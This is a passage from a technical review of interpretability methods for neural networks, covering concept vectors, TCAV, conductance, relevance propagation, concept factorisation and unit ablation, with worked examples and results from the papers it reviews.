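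| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 units | 41%, 120 units | 46%, 30 units |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 units | 16%, 140 units | 40%, 80 units |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 units | 16%, 110 units | 35%, 60 units |

The Gaussian ranking was best for probes with few units, but it did worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the units that hold information overlap with those the network uses, but are not the same. This is plausible, but the test favours Probeless, because the shift is proportional to the difference in means and Probeless chooses the units where that difference is largest. The linear ranking may benefit too, since it usually shared more units with Probeless than the Gaussian ranking did. The results show that the best units for a probe can be a poor choice for changing the output, but they don't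 show that the network ignores those units.

### Combining the units of an image network

How much does a combination improve on the best single unit? Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured this for the concepts in Broden, mainly in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They set each unit's threshold Tₖ as in Network Dissection and learned one weight per unit for each concept. The prediction for position p in an image is

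M(p) = σ(Σₖ wₖ × 1[aₖ(p) > Tₖ])

where 1[…] is 1 if unit k is active at p and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if M(p) is above ½, which means that the weights of the active units add up to more than 0. Fong and Vedaldi also trained probes to recognize whether an image contained the concept at all, using each unit's average activation. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit on new images.

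| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Recognizing the concept | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These shares are less impressive than they look, because a single unit is a combination in which all the other weights are zero. With enough data and successful training, a combination should never do worse than a single unit. Most of the exceptions came from a shortage of data. In layer 5, the combination recognized 133 concepts less well than a single unit did, and 103 of them had at most 20 training images.

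The size of the improvement is better evidence. Combinations performed about two to four times as well as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without them. In layer 5, outlining worked best with only part of the layer: about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) included the 16-unit version, the full combination and Network Dissection among its baselines.

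The outlining test does not fully check whether a combination is specific to one concept, because Fong and Vedaldi trained and scored the outlines for each concept only on images that contained it. A combination that outlines any animal would do nearly as well on "dog" as one that outlines only dogs, unless the dogs appear with other animals. The recognition test is a better check because it includes images without the concept.

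### Concept vectors and their stability

One can picture the activations of a layer as a space with one axis per unit, where each photograph is a point. A linear probe divides this space with a flat boundary, the plane where

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b = 0

The list of weights w is the normal to the plane, meaning it is at right angles to it, and it points to the side where the concept is present. Researchers call w a concept vector or concept activation vector, and use it to calculate how sensitive an output is to the concept.

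Different examples of the same concept can produce very different concept vectors. Suppose unit G responds to dogs and lawns, and unit H only to lawns. The table shows the normal to the plane that separates the two groups of examples with the widest margin, with G's weight first. It also shows the difference between the groups' mean activations, another common way to construct a concept vector.

| Photographs | Normal to the plane | Difference of means |
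|---|---|---|
| Lawns in half of each group | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| No lawns | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Lawns with every dog, none without | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The network is the same in all three cases, but the first and last normals are 72 degrees apart. The last vector represents lawn as much as it represents dog. Even with the balanced photographs in the first row, the two methods give vectors that are 45 degrees apart.

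The vector learned for a concept also depends on the training task. When Fong and Vedaldi trained combinations of units to outline concepts, the vector for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" and "horse", with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73. When they trained combinations to recognize concepts, it was closest to "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). This makes sense because a muzzle is good evidence that an image contains a dog but covers only a small part of the dog. A layer therefore has no single "dog" direction that is independent of the task.

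There is also evidence that the top units for a concept are stable across languages. Antverg and Belinkov used the Probeless ranking in a middle layer and found that 70 of the top 100 units for grammatical number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking rarely agreed across languages, so the result again depends on the method.

For language models, the direction may also depend on the prompt, according to the title of *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026). If so, a vector constructed with one prompt may not suit another. A researcher can at least check for known influences one at a time. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded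 more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only a state's position.

To test whether the probes detected only position, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, trained control probes on them, and subtracted the control probes' ROC areas from those of the real probes. The difference was positive for all 50 probes at the layers in the main results, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detected more than position, but this doesn't establish that new examples would produce the same directions.

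### Concepts without a separating plane

Some concepts may have no useful vector at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose their activations on two units cluster around these points:

tiger (1, 1), zebra (−1, −1), lion (1, −1), cow (−1, 1)

A straight line can separate any one of the four animals from the other three, so the network can classify them all. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The activations still contain information about stripes, but not along a single direction.

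Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the vector with a region. They use a kernel κ, a function that is higher the closer two points are, and define the concept density at a point h as

ρ(h) = average κ(h, examples with the concept) − average κ(h, examples without it)

If κ is e^(−d²), where d is the distance, the density at the tiger's point is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. The density is also 0.48 at the zebra's point, and it is −0.48 at the other two. Calculating the density for a new image requires comparing the image with every example, so in practice the method trains a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples. The concept activation region is where this classifier predicts that the concept is present.

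Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with planes in networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with and 200 without each concept. On new examples, the regions were substantially more accurate, especially in later layers. Testing on new examples is essential because, in a layer with 400 units or more, a plane can separate almost any 400 examples, even if their labels are random. A flexible region can also fit random labels, so it needs the same controls as any other probe. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared their classifiers with ones trained on shuffled labels, and nearly all of theirs were significantly better.

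They also calculated the share of each class that fell in a concept's region, such as the share of crows in the region for "black wings". These shares correlated with the true proportions at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For the sensitivity score based on concept vectors, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. The comparison somewhat favors the regions, because their score directly estimates how often a concept is present. The sensitivity score measures whether the concept affects the output, and a network may not rely on a bird's black wings even when the bird has them.

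Their medical example needs similar caution. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 patients, and their classifiers identified a patient's cancer grade from the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network had discovered the grading system. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the classifiers may only have recovered those scores. The classifiers here were also linear, so the example does not show that regions are needed.

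### Relating units to a hierarchy of concepts

Most of these methods treat "dog", "mammal" and "animal" as unrelated labels. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) instead takes its concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. ImageNet's classes are already in that hierarchy, so nobody had to label the broader concepts by hand.

HINT first uses gradients to find the positions in a layer most relevant to a concept. Gradients measure how much small changes in the layer would affect the network's output for that concept. HINT then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations at those positions from those of other concepts and the background. Finally, it estimates how much each unit contributes to the classifier. Because a linear classifier's weights treat units as independent, Wang and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing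 credit. They add each unit to many random groups of other units and average the change in the classifier's output.

Shapley values solve only part of the problem with weights. If A and B are identical and either is enough to recognize a dog, adding A helps only when B is not already in the group. Each unit therefore gets half the credit, and ten identical units would get a tenth each. This avoids the lasso probe's arbitrary choice between copies, but a unit with many copies can still look unimportant. Unit H would also get some credit for helping G, although H has no association with dogs. In tests with 20 units per concept, units chosen by Shapley value located people, animals and birds better than units chosen by weight or at random.

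In the last convolutional layers of VGG-19, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". The network's training classes were narrow, such as breeds of dog, and did not include these broader groups. The F1 score of the "mammal" classifier rose from 0.04 in an early layer to about 0.8 near the end. Other units contributed to less closely related concepts. Unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

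The number of units needed to represent a concept also differed between networks. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to locate any object in an ImageNet photograph, and counted a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 0.5. In VGG-16, accuracy was 64.7% with the top 10% of units in the chosen layer and 62.6% with the top 80%. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 59.7% with the top 10% to 70.7% with the top 80%, so the relevant information was spread over much more of the layer.

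## Attributing an output to concepts

A probe can show that a layer holds information about stripes, and the probe's weights can suggest which units hold it. Attribution methods instead estimate how much the stripes contributed to an output, such as the answer "zebra". They do this by dividing the output into contributions from parts of the input or the network. Researchers developed many of these methods for pixels and later extended them to units and concepts.

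### From gradients to conductance

A simple attribution for a unit is its activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If the activation is 4 and the gradient is 0.5, the attribution is 2. If the output is a linear function of the activation, the attribution equals the amount the output would fall if the activation were set to zero. Otherwise, the gradient describes the network only near the current activation.

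Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore add up the unit's effect along a path. The path starts at a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image, and changes gradually into the real input. If F is the output, y the unit's activation and α the position on the path, the unit's conductance is

conductance(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

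In practice, one divides the path into steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, and adds up the products. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this form, which requires less computation than the original formula because it doesn't go through every pixel separately. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to a network that ranks texts by how well they answer a query.

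The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Gradient times activation lacks this property. The table compares both measures for a unit with the drop in output when only that unit is set to zero. The first two rows follow examples by Dhamdhere and colleagues, with small errors in the printed versions corrected.

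| Output | Unit's activation, baseline to input | Gradient × activation | Conductance | Drop when the unit goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(y, 1) | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(y − 1, 0) | 0 to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| min(A + B, 1), for unit A | A and B both 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the output has levelled off, so the gradient is zero even though the unit produced the whole output. In the second row, gradient times activation is 11 times the output. In the third row, A and B are copies, so zeroing A doesn't change the output. Conductance splits the credit between them, as Shapley values do.

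Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten units with the highest conductance and set them to zero one at a time. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the class score, compared with 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation because removing units one at a time is nearly the same as computing a gradient. The third row of the table supports this argument, because both single-unit removal and gradient times activation miss a pair of units that together produce the output.

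Removing several units at once avoids some of this problem. Zeroing an average of 3.7 high-conductance units, out of the 5,484 in the layers examined, was enough to change the network's answer. Another test used each method to choose units that should be important for a class, then trained small classifiers on those units to tell five classes apart. With five units, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 units, it was 88% and 84%. So conductance seems better at finding a small number of important units, although each classifier was tested on only about 100 photographs.

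### The TCAV score

To attribute an output to a concept rather than a unit, one can replace the unit's axis with a concept vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. It is the sensitivity score that Crabbé and van der Schaar compared with their regions. Here v is the concept vector, trained against random photographs and scaled to a length of 1. For a photograph x, the sensitivity of a class to the concept is

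S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations in the layer and h the class score that the rest of the network computes from it. S is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units, the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradients for two photographs of zebras are (1, −2) and (2, −1). The sensitivities are

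0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4

0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.0

One of the two sensitivities is positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. If the second gradient were (20, −10), its sensitivity would be 10. The score would still be 0.5, but the average sensitivity would rise from 0.3 to 4.8. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based methods, uses this average as a "magnitude" version of the score.

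A TCAV score ignores the size of a concept's effect, so a score of 1 means only that the concept raises the class score for every photograph, however slightly. In a layer where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A researcher who compares TCAV scores between layers may therefore be measuring how nonlinear the network is after each layer rather than how important the concept is.

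Because even a random set of photographs produces a vector, Kim and colleagues train each concept's vector about 500 times, each time against different random photographs, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class failed this test, and "striped" was the most important texture wherever the vectors passed. But passing the test doesn't make a concept important, because with 500 runs, an average of 0.52 is highly significant if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The runs also use the same photographs of the concept, so if those are unrepresentative, all 500 vectors will have the same fault.

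Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, where it linked red to fire engines and, reflecting a gender stereotype, "female" to aprons. They also tried it on a network that grades eye disease in diabetics from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its association of these aneurysms with grade 1 is a plausible cause.

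### Can a score separate cows from grass?

Most photographs of cows also show grass. Suppose a layer has two units, J and K, like G and H in the example of dogs and lawns. J adds 1 for a cow and 1 for grass, while K outputs 1 if there is grass and 0 otherwise. One network computes its "cow" score as J − K, which does not depend on grass. Another uses J alone, so grass raises the score. A good measure of the effect of grass on the score should be zero for the first network and positive for the second.

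The table gives the sensitivity to "grass" for four ways of making the vector. The planes are those with the widest margin.

| Photographs used for the "grass" vector | Vector (J, K) | Network that ignores grass | Network that uses grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass always with cows, against neither | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Grass without cows, against neither | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cows in half of each group, separating plane | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
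| Cows in half of each group, difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.71 |

If every photograph of grass has a cow in it, the sensitivity is positive in both networks and TCAV gives both a score of 1. Photographs of empty meadows solve the problem in this case. Balancing the photographs gives the wrong answer for both networks if the direction comes from the separating plane. The plane gives the direction that best distinguishes grass from no grass, which is K alone, but grass also changes J. The difference of means gives the direction in which the activations move when grass appears, so it gives the right answer for both networks.

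A sensitivity of exactly zero would also give a TCAV score of 0, the same as if grass counted against cows. In a real network, small deviations from zero would decide the sign instead. The score leaves out the size of the sensitivity, which is what one needs to know here.

If the layer has only J, no choice of photographs helps, because cows and grass move the activations in the same direction and the two concepts have the same vector. This result would be correct, since a network with only J can't distinguish a cow from a patch of grass either.

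Kim and colleagues tested a correlated pair of concepts, picture and caption, by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. For one network, the caption always named the right class. For the others, random words replaced the captions at different rates. To find out which cue each network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions. All four networks relied more on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers the main cue varied by network. TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results.

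The test worked on two cues that always occurred together in the first network's training data. This is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues could separate the cues by shuffling all the pixels outside the caption. A meadow and its grass are harder to separate. The comparison also relied mainly on looking at plots for two classes. When 50 people used heatmaps of important pixels to judge which cue mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

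### Passing relevance back through chosen units

A heatmap can show that a dog's head mattered without showing whether the network used the fur or the eyes. Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, makes a separate heatmap for each unit. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on an older method that starts with the class score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, as "relevance". If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i that feeds into it receives

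Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where a is an activation and w a weight. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to its sum. They then receive 4 and 2. The total stays at 6 in every layer, much as the conductances of a layer add up to the change in output.

CRP adds a mask to isolate a unit's contribution. If the fur unit has a relevance of 4 and the eye unit 2, CRP can set the relevance of every unit in the layer except fur to zero and continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the fur is, and its values add up to 4. Stopping at the layer below instead shows which units the relevance came from. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced a VGG-16 unit for "animal on branch" back to units for horizontal wood and bright feathers. This gives a small concept graph, but it covers only one photograph, and people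 named the concepts.

In a ReLU network whose sums have no constants, the rule gives every unit exactly the same score as gradient times activation, so it has the same trouble with outputs that level off. It can also be unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and they receive 180 and −174. Modified versions of the rule reduce these problems, and CRP also works with them.

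Relevance can distinguish units that have similar activations. In a version of VGG-16, four units responded to buttons and keys and had similar activation maps. For a photograph of a remote control, the two units for round buttons had positive relevance and one for laptop keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. These units would look like duplicates in a co-activation graph, but the network uses them to tell the two classes apart.

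Achtibat and colleagues tested whether relevant units affect the answer, using a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They found the units most relevant to the watermark and set 20 of them to zero, one after another. The network's confidence in "safe" changed, but the watermark was not decisive. One of these units was also relevant to other classes with watermarked photographs, such as "whistle" and "mop", and to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore also harm answers based on legitimate features.

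People also judged whether a network's answer depended on a black border around the image. One network was trained to use the border and another was trained not to use it. Each explanation method was tested with a separate group of 25 people.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 74.9% | 52.6% |
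| Integrated gradients heatmaps | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was clearly the most useful. The people who saw integrated gradients performed at about chance level and reported the highest confidence. But everyone knew which flaw to look for, and a border is easy to recognize in an example image, so the test was easier than it would be with a flaw that nobody suspected.

### Factorising activations into concepts

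CRP assumes that a unit is a reasonable stand-in for a concept, and TCAV assumes that somebody has already thought of the concept. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for the concepts in the activations instead. They collect photographs that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cut crops from them. Each crop gives one row of a table A, with one column per unit. They then approximate the table as a product:

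A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. For example, if two concepts have the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), a crop with amounts 2 and 1 has activations of (2, 1, 4). Since no amount can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, so they tend to look like parts. People name a concept by looking at the crops with the largest amounts of it. A network that classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel seemed to rely on the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow.

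If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. In a test, people had to pick out the one crop of five that came from a different concept. Those without training in machine learning succeeded 67% of the time for sub-concepts, compared with 61% for the original concepts. Experts succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 70%, a difference that could be due to chance.

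To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amounts of the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and observe the class score Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of the variance in Y that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers m are fixed:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all m except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = m₁m₂, each is 4/7, and they add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Unlike TCAV's score, which reflects the sign of a concept's effect but not its size, the indices reflect only the size. If Y = 3m₁ − m₂, they are still 0.9 and 0.1, although the second concept now counts against the class.

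Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices because gradients in large networks are noisy, and become noisier further from the output. To compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores, they removed concepts from a ResNet-50 in the order of importance given by each measure and recorded the class score, using over 100,000 images. The score fell faster with the Sobol order than with the TCAV order, and rose faster when they added the concepts one by one. The results are plots without a summary number, and the test favors the Sobol index because it changes the same concept amounts that the index varies. Still, the test shows that the extracted concepts matter to the class score.

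A separate test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. A utility of 1 means people predicted as well with explanations as without them.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE, an earlier concept method | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

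CRAFT raised people's average accuracy on the husky task from 62% to 94%. On the leaf task, it did only slightly better than heatmaps. On the fox task, people did worse with CRAFT than without it. The fox task was about understanding complex failures, which is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

### Linking concepts between layers

TCAV and CRAFT connect a concept to the final answer but don't show how a network builds a late concept, such as "wheel on the road", from earlier ones. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, measure such links with a version of TCAV. They divide the photographs of a class into regions by clustering activations, and group similar regions in each layer into concepts. Each concept has a centre q, the average of its regions' activations. For an earlier concept with vector v and a later one with centre q, the sensitivity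 is

S(x) = −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v

where f(x) is now the activations in the later layer, and the gradient is with respect to the earlier one. S is positive if moving the earlier activations towards the first concept brings the later ones closer to the second. The link's weight is the share of the later concept's regions for which this happens. If it happens for 45 of 50 regions of "wheel on the road" when the earlier concept is "wheel", the weight is 0.9. As with TCAV, 0.9 describes how consistent the effect is. A thick line in the graph can stand for a tiny effect.

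Kowal and colleagues built these graphs for ResNet50, VGG16, MobileNetv3 and two vision transformers. They checked the concepts by choosing one at random in each layer and pushing the activations away from it. Over 50 ImageNet classes, this reduced accuracy faster than pushing in random directions. To check the links, they averaged the weights on all paths from a concept to the class and compared this average with the class scores for the concept's regions alone. The average and the scores rose together in the plots for VGG16 and one transformer.

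The second check could succeed even if the weights between the middle layers mean little, because a region that shows most of a tow truck will get a high score for "tow truck" and its concept will probably also have strong links to the class. A better test would suppress an early concept and measure whether the later concepts with the strongest links to it change most.

The graphs suggest that networks use the most concepts, around 20 per class, at 30% to 40% of their depth, and only about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. For "tow truck", over half of ResNet50's concepts in late layers concerned the background, compared with one concept in a transformer. The number of concepts depends partly on the clustering, so the comparison between networks is more reliable than the counts.

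*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network's own units as the building blocks and links groups of them. For each target unit, it finds the 50 image patches that activate the unit most. It then estimates how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to those activations, using gradients along a path in a method similar to conductance. The path starts with that layer's activations all at zero rather than with a black image. NeurFlow keeps the 16 units with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and repeats the procedure for each of them.

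Because a unit can respond to several things, NeurFlow sorts the target's patches into clusters and calculates a separate weight for each cluster. It divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions, so contributions of 6, −3 and 1 become weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. NeurFlow then groups units whose patches have similar representations in the network, and the link between two groups is the sum of the weights between their units. A unit can belong to several groups.

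The tests used ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet. Cao and colleagues removed units from the previous layer and counted how many of the target's top 50 patches changed. When they removed single units, this count correlated with the estimated contribution at above 0.6 in every layer tested, and almost perfectly in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation weakened as they removed more units together, up to 50. Across 50 classes, removing the chosen units also lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while removing random units had little effect. But random units are an easy baseline to beat, because many of them may be inactive for the class.

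NeurFlow also tests a pair of correlated concepts more naturally than captions do. Earlier work had compared captions of photographs and concluded that ResNet50 relied on flower petals to recognize bees. Bees often sit on flowers, so captions alone can't establish this. In a late layer, Cao and colleagues found separate groups of units for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the photographs that the network misclassified as "bee" strongly activated the petal and background groups. When the researchers removed those groups, the network no longer output "bee", while removing random units made almost no difference.

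They then checked which images' "bee" scores fell the most when a group was removed. These images did show petals or green backgrounds, and the test included small patches, which can show a petal without a bee. This is better evidence than the captions, but it would be stronger if the groups shared no units, because a unit in the petal group may also respond to bees, and removing it removes both responses.

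### Objections to the examples and the baseline

One objection to TCAV is that the result depends on which photographs the researcher chooses. As a partial check, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other images by how closely they match the vector. When they sorted striped images by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, so the vector had picked up suits and ties. For similar concepts, such as brown and black hair, they train the vector to separate one from the other instead of from random photographs. These checks can reveal a bad vector, but a person still has to notice the problem and find better examples. Many people would not notice it if the examples of grass were meadows with cows in them, because those look like good pictures of grass.

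Methods that discover their own concepts don't need hand-picked examples, but they still depend on the researcher's choices. In CRAFT, the researcher chooses the photographs, the layer and the number of concepts. If every photograph has both a cow and grass, some crops may still show only one of them, which could allow the factorisation to separate the two. Whole photographs would give it no basis for doing so.

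The choice of baseline raises a similar objection. Suppose a unit responds to black fur and has an activation of 1 for both a black cat and the black baseline image. If its activation stays at 1 along the whole path between them, its conductance is zero, even if the network relies on it to recognize the cat. With a white baseline, where the unit is inactive, it would get credit. Dhamdhere and colleagues reply that every attribution method has to change something and observe the result, and that the baseline only makes the change explicit. This is a fair defence of using a baseline, but it doesn't justify choosing a black one, so a researcher should check whether the ranking of units stays the same with a different baseline.

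Fel and colleagues raise the same issue for image regions. Some methods cut out a region and fill the rest with a constant colour, which can itself affect the activations. Fel and colleagues use rectangular crops instead, arguing that modern networks see many crops in training. Kowal and colleagues fill the surroundings with zeros to keep the context from influencing the concept. Both choices have drawbacks, since a rectangular crop of a cow will usually include some grass, and a cow on a black background is unlike anything in the training data.

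## Testing associations by switching units off and on

To check an attribution, a researcher can change the unit's activation, run the rest of the network and observe the output. Suppose units a and b both have an activation of 1 for photographs with dogs and 0 for all others, and the network computes its "dog" score as

y = 2a + 0b

Units a and b both correlate perfectly with dogs and with the score, so no measure of association can distinguish them. But setting a to zero lowers the score for a dog from 2 to 0, while setting b to zero changes nothing.

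### Ways to change a unit

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that does not come from the current input. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resampled ablation uses its activation for another input. The other input can be chosen at random, or it can match the current one in everything except the concept. According to Barez and colleagues, studies of language models usually take the replacement from an altered version of the input.

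The choice matters if the unit's activation is never zero. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for photographs with dogs and 4 for those without, half the photographs have dogs, and the output equals the activation. The table shows how the output changes.

| Replacement | Photograph with a dog | Photograph without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −4 |
| Mean (5) | −1 | +1 |
| Random photograph, on average | −1 | +1 |
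| Matching photograph, dog removed or added | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation has the largest effect, but most of that effect is unrelated to dogs, because the unit's activation is at least 4 for every photograph. Substituting the activation from the matching photograph removes only the 2 points that depend on the dog.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). A likely reason is that ReLU units are often at zero already. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a tenth of the photographs and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never outputs, so mean ablation changes its output for every photograph, while zero ablation changes it for only a tenth of them.

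Ablation tests whether the network needs a unit for some result. To test whether the unit suffices, one can force it to a high activation and see whether the result appears, or ablate all the other units and see whether the result survives. Barez and colleagues use the latter test. If M is the network's performance on a task, then for a chosen group of units

necessity = 1 − M(group ablated) / M(intact network)

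sufficiency = M(all other units ablated) / M(intact network)

Being necessary for an output and being sufficient for it are separate properties of a unit. If the output is max(a, b), a high value of either unit is sufficient for a high output, so neither unit is necessary. If the output is min(a, b), both units must be high, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen group of units with random groups of the same size and measuring the effect on other tasks too, because an ablation that damages the whole network would also score high on necessity.

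### The dispute over class-selective units

If the units that respond mainly to one class matter most to a network's performance, removing them should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. The rank correlation between this rise and the unit's class selectivity index was 0.095 for digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. Removing selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

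Part of the negative correlation for CIFAR-10 may come from combining layers, because units in deeper layers were more selective and removing them did less damage. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found the negative relationship mostly in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network and that studying them might be misleading.

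Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the effect of removing a unit has to be measured for each class separately. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall drop, since (23 + 15)/365 is about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

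Some of these drops could be due to chance, because the largest of 365 changes in accuracy will usually be well above zero even if the ablation has no systematic effect. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the answer is right for 5% of the images, at random in either direction. The largest drop would typically be about 5 points with 200 test images per class, as Zhou and colleagues had for scenes, and about 10 points with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images per class. A drop of 50 points is far larger than either. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random mixtures of units, which had just as many chances of a large drop, and these did less damage to any one class than ablating individual units did.

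Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But switching off more selective units caused larger drops in accuracy on the class each unit affected most. The two studies therefore agree on the measurements but differ on which one shows that a unit matters. The effect on particular classes is more relevant for explaining a particular answer.

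Averaging over classes doesn't explain everything, though. A drop of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points if there are 365 classes, but by 2.3 points if there are ten. Yet in a network that classified ten digits, Morcos and colleagues found many highly selective units whose removal hardly affected accuracy. Redundancy could be the reason. In 2018, Amjad and others replicated the result for single units, but selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

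Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to relying on ablation at all. Removing a unit from a trained network shows what happens when a unit that was present throughout training is missing. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed selectivity during training, by minimizing

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity index)

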